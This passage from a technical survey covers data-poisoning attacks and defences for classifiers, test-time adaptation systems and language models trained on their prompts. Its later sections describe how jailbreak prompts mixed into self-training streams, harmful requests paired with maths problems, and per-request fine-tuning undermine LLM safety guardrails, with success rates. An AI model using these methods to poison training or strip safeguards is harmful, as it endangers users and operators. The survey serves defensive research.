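An attacker can also do damage without moving the filter much. Data sanitisation, for years a common defence against poisoning, removes unusual examples from a dataset before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this defence on simple linear classifiers trained once on a fixed dataset. The results are old, but they show why resemblance to other data is a weak test.

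The experiments tested five filters, one at a time. Two measured how far an example lay from the average of its class, either in every direction or only along the line between the two class averages. A third measured the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour. The other two flagged examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, or that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the attack had to do damage whichever filter the defender used.

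The attacks raised error on two text datasets, from 3% to 24% on Enron spam detection and from 12% to 29% on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

Part of the method was to put the poisoned examples close together. Outliers in a tight group have near neighbours, so they do not look isolated. Grouping also makes the model fit the poison more closely, so the examples no longer stand out as badly fitted. Koh and colleagues proved that for these classifiers, crowding the poison into a few places does not reduce the attacker's influence, provided the accepted region is fixed and convex (without dents or holes). Copies of just two points, one in each class, can produce any classifier that a varied set of poison can. A little random noise keeps the copies from being identical.

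Grouping poisoned points doesn't get them past filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. Against these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful points the filter would accept. In the fastest version, the attacker first chooses a bad classifier, then looks for permitted points that would make the defender's training settle near it. Such points fit the bad classifier well, so they can also pass the filter that rejects points with poor fit. This method took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while a more direct search took 286 minutes.

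Stronger regularisation limits the influence of any single example, but it did not reliably help. It made the model less able to fit both the poison and the clean data at once, so error on clean data often rose.

The attacker in these experiments had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or a rougher training method, the poor-fit filter became much more effective, but the other filters did not. The attack also did less damage on some datasets. Error in telling handwritten ones from sevens barely changed, and error in telling dogs from fish rose from about 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets were more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and less clearly separated classes. A person might also have noticed the text poison, since its word counts didn't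 have to correspond to any grammatical message.

An obvious fix is to calculate the filter's limits from clean data alone. That would have stopped the drift in Kloft and Laskov's detector, but it would also have stopped the detector from adapting. It would have helped much less on Enron, where an attacker who placed the poison within limits calculated from clean data did almost as well as one who kept recalculating the limits as the poison changed. A clean reference set would expose the tight groups of poisoned points, whose nearest neighbours are mostly other poison, but it would not expose harmful points in a region that is wide because honest data varies widely there.

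### Comparing with verified examples

A reference set can also include known poison. Koh and colleagues were doubtful about learning from past attacks because future poison may not look like past poison. They also left open whether a small trusted set could stop an attacker without rejecting legitimate but unusual data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) takes up both points by comparing training images with a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It looks for more poison from the same attack, so the poisoned images must resemble one another but need not resemble those from earlier attacks.

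On CIFAR-10, the verified set contains 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a vector $z$. For each unverified image $i$, SAGE computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}},$$

where $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With two poisoned images against 20 clean ones, each poisoned image must on average carry ten times the weight of a clean one. SAGE does not train on the verified set, which is far too small for that, and the poison in the remaining data can't shift the comparison.

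The main tests used clean-label attacks, which slightly alter 500 of the 50,000 training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. Without a defence, two of the three attacks succeeded in 75–100% of trials and the third in 15–35%. With SAGE, none succeeded in more than 5% of trials. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed at most 2% of the training set, but between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean. EPIC, another defence that uses no verified examples, protected about as well against one of these attacks but discarded about 40% of the data.

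SAGE was weaker against backdoors. It cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks from roughly 90–94% to 13–46%, and a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still useful to an attacker. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

The verified set is small, but it may take a lot of work to assemble. SAGE draws it from the poisoned training data itself, so the attacker may have supplied some of the images, though not the verdicts on them. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert inspecting them at random must look at about 200 on average to encounter two poisoned ones, and must then recognise them. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison. At that rate, the expert would need to inspect about 1,400 images on average.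 An investigator who already has evidence of an attack might find examples faster.

Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the set verified as clean. The risk is serious, since they report that earlier defences built on supposedly clean reference data failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. They also did not test attackers who adapt to SAGE, and they make no claim about an attacker who knows which images were verified. Even without that knowledge, an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike. Each image might then do less harm, but the two known poisoned images would be a poorer guide to the rest.

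All the tests used images and a fixed training set, so we don't know how well SAGE would work on a stream. When the verified clean images were chosen at random instead of evenly across the classes, SAGE wrongly discarded several times as many clean images. This could be a problem for a continual learner, which would have no verified examples of a new class and might discard much of the clean data it needs to learn that class. Adding verified examples of each new class would prevent this, but someone would have to verify them while the attacker could be supplying candidates.

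## Image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled test inputs

An image classifier trained on clear photographs makes more errors on foggy or blurred ones. Test-time adaptation tries to reduce these errors by adjusting the classifier to the images it receives after deployment. These images have no labels, and the operator often no longer has the training data, so there is usually no trusted set to compare them with. Some methods use the model's own confidence as a check, and others have no check.

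### How the model adapts

The methods that researchers have attacked most change a network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. For a value $z$ in one channel of signals, such a layer outputs

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary classifier keeps the mean and variance from its training. An adapting one recomputes them from the current batch of test images:

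$$\mu = \mathrm{mean}(z), \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{mean}\bigl((z-\mu)^2\bigr).$$

As in NEO, subtracting the mean removes much of the shift that fog or blur causes.

Many methods also adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Without labels, they can't measure how often the model is wrong, so they use the entropy of its predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. TENT, a 2020 method that many later ones build on, takes a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each batch to lower the average entropy. (Test-time reinforcement learning uses a similar signal for language models, namely agreement among a model's own answers.)

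The effect of such a step is easiest to see with two classes. Let $a$ be the model's score for the first class minus its score for the second, so that the first class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Then

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes $a$ further from zero without changing its sign, so the model assigns a higher probability to its initial prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

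Adapting to unlabelled test inputs often helps, because most of the classifier's first guesses are right, but it can also make the classifier less accurate. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that TENT cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 43.8% to 19.7%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, TENT raised the error rate from 46% to 60% even without an attacker.

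### Confidence as a filter

Like EATA, SAR learns only from images whose predictions have low entropy. SoTTA skips an image if the probability of its most likely class is too low. These filters keep out images that would cause large, unreliable updates, but they let in images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) measured how well entropy tracks correctness in a related setting, image classification with CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. One way to classify an image with CLIP is to make 64 random crops of it, keep the crops with the lowest entropy and average their predictions. Sukumar and Thayasiyam focused on images that this method got wrong even though at least one crop gave the right answer, since a better choice of crops could have corrected the error. They used half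 the crops to identify these images and the other half to test the entropy ranking, so that their choice of images wouldn't bias the result.

When the model classified one crop of a difficult image correctly and another incorrectly, choosing by entropy picked the correctly classified crop about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Across all images, it did so 74–79% of the time. Choosing crops by entropy gave the right answer for 20.2% of the difficult images, compared with 17.2% for random choice and 84.0% for a selector given the correct labels.

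Part of the explanation is that entropy depends only on how concentrated a prediction is, so a prediction of 99% cat has the same entropy as one of 99% dog. The audit doesn't cover methods that adapt to whole batches, and its percentages may not apply to them, but any filter that uses entropy alone can't distinguish between such predictions.

Confidence may be a fair guide for ordinary images, but an attacker can look for images for which it isn't. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested two confidence-based filters on batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. The malicious images mostly had low entropy, and they still made up at least 15% of the images that remained after filtering. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) found that their poisoned images had lower entropy than benign ones.

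### How one user's image changes another's result

A frozen classifier handles each image separately, but when a model normalises with batch statistics, every image in a batch can affect the results for the others. Suppose a channel holds 200 values, one per image, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker controls ten of the images and raises their values to 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. Ignoring the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, a value of 2 from another user's image now becomes $(2-1)/4.5$, or about 0.22, instead of staying at 2. The later layers therefore receive a different signal even though that user's image hasn't changed.

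The attacker's images also influence the update to $\gamma$ and $\beta$. That effect can last beyond the batch, whereas the model recomputes its statistics for each batch. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem but usually perform worse.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, built an attack on this effect, which they called the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong label $y'$ to another user's image $x'$. Wu and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation:

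$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} L\bigl(f(x';\theta^*),\,y'\bigr), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{adapt}}\bigl(X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{ben}};\theta\bigr).$$

Here $X_{\text{mal}}$ contains the attacker's images, $X_{\text{ben}}$ contains everyone else's, and $f(x';\theta^*)$ is the adapted model's prediction for the victim's image. The loss $L$ is small when that prediction matches the attacker's label. In the inner problem, the model recomputes the batch statistics and then adapts to the batch, for example by lowering entropy. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses images that lead the adapted model to make the desired mistake.

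Solving both levels repeatedly would be slow. Since the model usually takes only one small step per batch, Wu and colleagues ignored the change in $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and kept only the change in the statistics. The attacker can then compute how each pixel of the malicious images affects the victim's prediction, and adjust the pixels over many rounds. With this shortcut, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the model uses.

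The table gives the range of attack success rates across six adaptation methods, with batches of 200 images.

| Dataset | 2.5% of batch malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 58–81% | 93–99% | 100% | not tested |
| CIFAR-100-C | not tested | 26–47% | 72–94% | about 100% |
| CIFAR-10-C | not tested | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |

An attacker can also try to lower overall accuracy. When 10% of each batch was malicious, TENT's error rate on honest ImageNet-C images rose from 45% to 75%. An attacker can make a targeted attack harder to notice by adding a term to the attack's objective that preserves accuracy on the other images. On CIFAR-10-C, this limited the accuracy loss to about two points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

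Wu and colleagues first tried to counter the attack by mixing training-time statistics into the batch statistics and using only training-time statistics in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C, this reduced the attack's success by about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker with more images could still succeed.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the model's later behaviour rather than on a single batch. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, makes images that leave the substitute highly uncertain, and submits them before the unpoisoned images arrive. The paper tests the attack on test-time training, which updates a model by having it solve an artificial task on each new input. Ten poisoned images caused a 34.37% drop in performance, and poisoning a tenth of the data caused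 a 6.13% drop. The attack also worked against TENT and two other methods, and none of the four defences tested was effective.

### Attackers with less access

Su and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that the danger of these 2023 attacks has been overstated. The Distribution Invading Attack requires the other users' images and the model's current weights, which change with every batch and normally stay on the operator's servers. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have both. In Cong and colleagues' work, the attacker submits all the poison before the model starts adapting to honest data, which an outsider could rarely arrange.

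Su and colleagues place stricter restrictions on the attacker, who knows the model's design and original weights, as anyone would with a public model, but not its current weights. The attacker cannot access other users' images. They must submit poisoned images among benign ones while the model is adapting, and every image they submit counts towards a fixed limit.

They then designed an attack for these rules. The attacker keeps a copy of the original model and, after each submission, trains the copy to reproduce the live model's answers. The copy roughly follows the live model as it changes, so the attacker can use it to design the next batch of poison. The attacker alters the images while keeping the signals they produce in the network's intermediate layers statistically close to those from clean images, which makes the damage more likely to carry over to clean images.

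One version of the poison makes the model rule out the correct class and spread its probability evenly over the wrong ones. This works well against methods such as TENT, in which uncertain images cause large updates. Another version makes the model confident in a single wrong class, which helps the poison pass confidence filters. It pairs each true class with a different wrong class because some methods give less weight to a class that comes up too often.

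The next table gives error rates on honest CIFAR-10-C images. The 2023 attacks are in versions that Su and colleagues adapted to their rules.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Stronger of the two 2023 attacks | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

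Without adaptation, the model had an error rate of 43.8%. TENT and EATA did worse than this under the new attacks, while the other three methods still did much better. On ImageNet-C, even TENT had a lower error rate under attack (78.0%) than the model without adaptation (82.1%).

These rules restrict the attacker's knowledge far more than its control. The attacker supplied half the images in the stream and could change each pixel in them by up to 30% of its range, which people would often notice. Wu and colleagues limited the change to about 3% in one of their tests. It is encouraging that CoTTA and ROID held up so well against such a strong attacker.

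Su and colleagues also added protections one at a time to plain entropy minimisation to see which ones matter. An entropy filter cut the error rate under the uncertain poison from 73.9% to 35.9%, but under the confident poison only from 54.1% to 46.2%. Then training the model to give consistent predictions on randomly altered copies of each image cut the two rates to 20.1% and 24.0%. Adding a slow-moving average of the model's weights brought them to 19.8% and 20.2%, about the same as TENT's error rate with no attack.

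*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of attack to federated learning, where many devices adapt their own copies of a model and a server combines the updates. The attacker never shares a batch with the victims, but the poison can reach them through the combined model. In the main tests, the attacker controlled five of the ten devices and poisoned half the images in their batches. With TENT and simple averaging of the updates, accuracy on honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. A model that never adapted scored 53.2% on CIFAR-100-C, so the attack removed most of the benefit of adapting there.

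CoTTA had resisted the attacks by Su and colleagues, but here its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell from 65.9% to 50.7%. The spread of poison between devices explains only part of this drop. When the devices shared nothing, CoTTA's accuracy on honest devices was still 4.5 points lower in the attack condition than in the clean one. The same gap for TENT was 1.4 points.

### Replacing the mean with the median

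An attacker can move a mean as far as they like with a single value if nothing limits that value. If $m$ of $n$ values are malicious and lie a distance $L$ above the honest mean, the overall mean shifts by $(m/n)L$. A median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. If it lay above every honest value, all the values from the median upwards would be malicious, and these make up at least half of the total. The same argument applies below the honest values.

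Park and colleagues use this property in MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with the median $\eta$:

$$\eta = \mathrm{median}(z), \qquad \rho^2 = \mathrm{mean}\bigl((z-\eta)^2\bigr).$$

The layer then uses $\eta$ and $\rho^2$ in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. In the earlier example, ten malicious values, each equal to 20, moved the mean from 0 to 1. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the same ten move the median only to about 0.07. An attacker who controls more of the batch can move the median further, by up to about 0.3 standard deviations with 20% of the values and almost 1 with 40%.

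MedBN protects the variance less well, because $\rho^2$ is still a mean. In the example, the standard deviation would rise to about 4.6. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread. It gave strong protection but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the mean.

MedBN greatly weakened the Distribution Invading Attack. With 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch malicious, the attack's success rate against TENT fell from 72.4% to 18.4%. On ImageNet-C, with 10% malicious, it fell from 91.5% to 0.4%. MedBN also helped against an attack meant to raise the overall error rate. For a model that only recomputes its batch statistics, that attack raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 81.5% with ordinary normalisation, but only from 69.6% to 69.7% with MedBN.

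Performance on clean data fell by the difference between the two starting points, which was about three percentage points on ImageNet-C and less than one point on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about MedBN and tries to keep the median of the malicious images close to that of the benign images. This attack succeeded 7.5% of the time against TENT with MedBN, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. An attacker could do better by dropping the extra requirement, so the test is weak evidence of how MedBN would perform against the strongest possible attack.

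Nguyen and Nguyen have since tried a more effective attack. It creates a backdoor that makes the model assign images containing a trigger, such as a small patch on an object, to a chosen class. The attacker chooses the trigger but can't see the victims' images or the model's current weights. They simulate mixed batches on the public original model and adjust their own images until the shared statistics push triggered images into the chosen class. On CIFAR-10-C, this succeeded 79–96% of the time against five methods with ordinary batch normalisation, while the trigger alone succeeded only about 3% of the time. Against MedBN, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

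MedBN uses a median, which depends only on the middle of the data, so a small change to most values doesn't move it. An attacker who searches for harmful images by computing gradients through MedBN therefore gets little guidance on how to shift the median and may miss an attack that exists. Nguyen and Nguyen searched with ordinary batch normalisation instead, where every value affects the mean, and found that the resulting images also worked against MedBN.

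Their 80% isn't directly comparable with the 18.4% that Park and colleagues measured, because the victims' images now carry a trigger chosen by the attacker. But it does suggest that some of MedBN's apparent strength came from a weak search. The proof about the median remains valid, but it only limits how far the median can move, and small moves in many channels may be enough to change a prediction.

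Averaging the model's weights over time, as CoTTA does, cut the trigger attack's success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images raised it to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen did not design the attack around the averaging, so an attack that did target it might succeed more often.

A newer defence, SAFER (Koziak and Guo, 2026, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*), works on the predictions instead of the statistics. It makes several randomly altered copies of each image, always with some smoothing to weaken malicious noise. It then compares the predictions for the original and the copies, discards the one that agrees least with the others, and averages the rest, giving more weight to those that agree. The model adapts using this average.

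Koziak and Guo report better resistance for several adaptation methods on three datasets. Their attacker prepared the malicious images in advance on a separate model, which is a weaker test than using noise designed to survive the smoothing. Agreement can also mislead without an attacker. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found in their CLIP audit that, on images where a better choice of crops could have helped, the crops most typical of their image were slightly less likely to be right.

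## Language models that train on the prompts they are given

Like TENT, which makes an image classifier more confident in its own predictions, some methods for language models need no labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model to agree with itself across many answers to the same question. Researchers have mostly run this method on fixed sets of test questions, but it needs only questions, so a deployed model could in principle train on whatever its users type.

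### Voting on the answer

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each one, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then takes 32 of the 64 solutions and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely, and the updated model writes the solutions used in later votes.

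The verifier here is agreement among the model's own answers, and it often works well. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. The MATH-500 result was close to what the model reached when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers. The method helped less for models with little prior knowledge of the task. Mistral-Nemo, for example, solved almost no AIME problems before or after training.

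### When a wrong answer leads

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model votes with three samples. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample is wrong, and let $a$ be the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. In the simplest version of the training, each rewarded wrong sample pushes $a$ up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and each rewarded right sample pushes it down in proportion to $p$. A wrong sample earns its reward unless both of the others are right, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a right sample the chance is $1-p^2$. The average change in $a$ is then proportional to

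$$p(1-p)\bigl[(1-(1-p)^2)-(1-p^2)\bigr] = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

a formula that Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses to study how such training goes wrong. It is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. If the wrong answer starts with 55% of the samples and the step size is 10 (large, to keep the example short), its share grows on average to 61%, 73%, 87% and 94% over four rounds. If it had started at 45%, the right answer would have reached 94% instead.

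He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that every reward based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, sharpens the preferences the model started with. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every method, and the methods differed only in when the fall began.

A vote can go wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the model may have drawn too few samples to reveal which answer is most common. With two possible answers, $m$ samples and a probability $\rho$ that each sample is right, the chance that the vote misses the most common answer is at most

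$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but drawing more samples helps only if the most common answer is right. The table shows how often the vote is wrong.

| Chance that one sample is right | 3 samples | 65 samples | 1,001 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 57% | 79% | over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, a small sample at least lets the right answer win sometimes by luck.

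Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside supervision, a model generally can't detect when its most common answer is wrong, because a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one. Their method addresses the sampling problem by making smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also addresses weak votes. It uses negative labels to rule out other answers and rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, so a wrong answer with strong agreement would still be rewarded.

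Zuo and colleagues found one reason why TTRL works despite so many wrong pseudo-labels. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gets zero reward. The 92% somewhat overstates the quality of the training signal, though, because most of those rewards are zeros, and whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

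The protection also fades as training makes the answers more alike, because fewer wrong answers then differ from the pseudo-label. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a small Qwen model trained with TTRL. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%, while label accuracy stayed near 70%.

### How one prompt affects the others

In extreme cases, a model trained this way gives the same answer to every problem. Self-agreement on each problem separately wouldn't cause that. Ding's explanation is that problems share weights. In his model, the preference on problem $i$ is

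$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all of them (a habit of giving short answers, say) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the link. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training, but $v$ collects pushes from every problem.

If the problems lean in different directions, their pushes on $v$ mostly cancel. A small imbalance can still grow while $p$ is intermediate (between 21% and 79% in the three-sample case). With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse occurs above a number of problems roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small network, the collapse disappeared.

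This fits his earlier finding with colleagues that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led the model to game the reward. They recommend the method for small, specialised datasets, where it avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. But they didn't test it on data that an attacker had influenced, and when users share a model's weights, an attacker can also change the answers to other people's prompts.

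### Harmful prompts in the stream

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone mixes harmful requests into the questions a model trains on. The researchers used TTRL to train five small Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on competition maths problems from AMC. They then repeated the training with added jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training. They added six jailbreak prompts for every ten maths problems, so about three in eight of the combined prompts were jailbreaks. The jailbreak prompts came from three collections, tested one at a time.

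Training on maths alone changed the models' safety very little, except that Llama-3B became much safer on one collection. The added prompts had a large effect. The table shows the share of held-out jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by another model, before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
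| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Their results support this well for refusals but less well for compliance, since the models started out mostly compliant in only three of the fifteen cases. The model became more harmful in one of those cases, hardly changed in another and stopped complying altogether in the third.

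They attribute the difference to how the vote works. The program takes the last token of each response as its answer, which suits maths problems whose responses end in a number. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so most of their votes go to one label, while harmful responses end in many different ways and split their votes. Suppose a model refuses in 17 of 64 samples and complies in the other 47. If all the refusals end in the same token and no more than ten of the harmful responses share an ending, refusal wins the vote with just over a quarter of the samples. This could explain the Qwen-0.5B result in the last column, although the published figures don't show the individual votes.

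So an attacker who floods such a system with harmful requests may well make it safer. The attacker can still do damage, because maths performance fell in every case. The next table gives accuracy on AMC.

| Model | Before training | After maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
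| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models kept part of their gains, but Llama-3B ended up below its starting point under all three injections. Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the smaller share of maths. By my arithmetic, that amounts to about 219 steps' worth of maths, which might explain a slightly smaller gain but not a fall below the start. The models seem to have undergone something like Ding's collapse. In the training logs, they had begun to reuse stock openings and answers across unrelated problems, and Llama-1B often gave the answer 0.

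When Khattar and colleagues instead added 50 harmless instruction-following requests, all five models also became more willing to answer jailbreak prompts. Llama-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 20%, and its maths accuracy after training fell from 31.5% to 16.9%. The researchers suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. A system that learned from normal mixed traffic might therefore change in the same way without an attacker.

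### Tying harm to a correct answer

In a more deliberate attack, the attacker combines a harmful request and a maths problem in one prompt and asks the model to answer both. The response ends with the maths answer, so the samples can agree on a number and earn the reward. Training then reinforces the whole response, including the harmful part.

In the strongest case, Llama-8B's rate of harmful answers on a separate set of jailbreak prompts rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. Both Qwen models also became more harmful. But the result depended on which harmful requests the combined prompts contained. With a different set of requests, Llama-8B became more harmful for about 100 steps and then recovered, and the Qwen model tested did not become more harmful.

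Khattar and colleagues tried a simple filter that gives a reward only when the winning answer is a number. With plain jailbreak prompts, it prevented both the change in safety and the loss of maths accuracy in the model they tested. It failed against combined prompts, which do produce a number, because it checks only the end of the response and the harmful content is elsewhere.

### Training inside a single request

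In TTRL, changes to the weights carry over from one prompt to the next. Other systems adapt the model to a single request and then discard the changes, so one user's data can't affect another user's answers. A user can still use the training to undermine the model's safety rules. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) showed this on seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

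The researchers considered three kinds of access. In the self-supervised setting, the model trains only on the text of the user's prompt. In the few-shot setting, the user also supplies a few example exchanges. In the generation-phase setting, the user supplies the beginning of the desired answer, and the model trains to produce it. They gave each model 50 harmful requests, tried each one ten times, and counted a request as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

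Without any training, the average success rate was 4%. Training on the prompt alone raised it to 17%, even though the prompts contained no special wording. The few-shot attack reached 95% and the generation-phase attack 93%. These averages are for training a small set of add-on weights. Training on the prompt alone had little effect on the two largest models, but the other two attacks still succeeded against them in 78–96% of cases at five steps, their most effective common setting.

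The attacks also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service, where ten training steps raised the success rates on the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to 100% and 98%. Antonelli and colleagues put the cost at less than two dollars. Training on the prompt alone achieved nothing on this service.

Allowing ten attempts makes the attacks look stronger than allowing one would, but individual attempts on GPT-OSS still succeeded 81% and 68% of the time. Heavily trained models sometimes only repeated the start of a compliant answer, and a standard safety judge classified all 50 such outputs in one test as harmful. The researchers therefore also checked that an answer had real content before counting it as a success.

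### Comparing the model before and after

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector. It doesn't inspect the user's training data. Instead, it measures what the training did to the model. The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions $q_i$, each with the start of a compliant answer $t_i$, and measures the model's perplexity on each answer. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text likely. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the adapted ones, the drop on each item is

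$$D_i = \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(t_i \mid q_i) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i).$$

The detector tests whether the update has made harmful answers in general more likely. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops across the set and flags the request if the result exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 across models.

On four models, the detector caught every few-shot attack in the test and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless requests. The test included only about 50 harmless requests per model, so 2% is one false alarm.

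Antonelli and colleagues doubt that the detector would stop an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might guess what the private set contains, or add a training term that keeps the model's behaviour steady on a similar public set. Guessing may not be very hard, because the private set in their experiments came from a public benchmark. In a system that keeps its updates, an attacker might also spread the change over many requests so that no single update triggers an alarm. Comparing the current model with the original, rather than with the version just before the update, would help detect this.

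### Checking the vote

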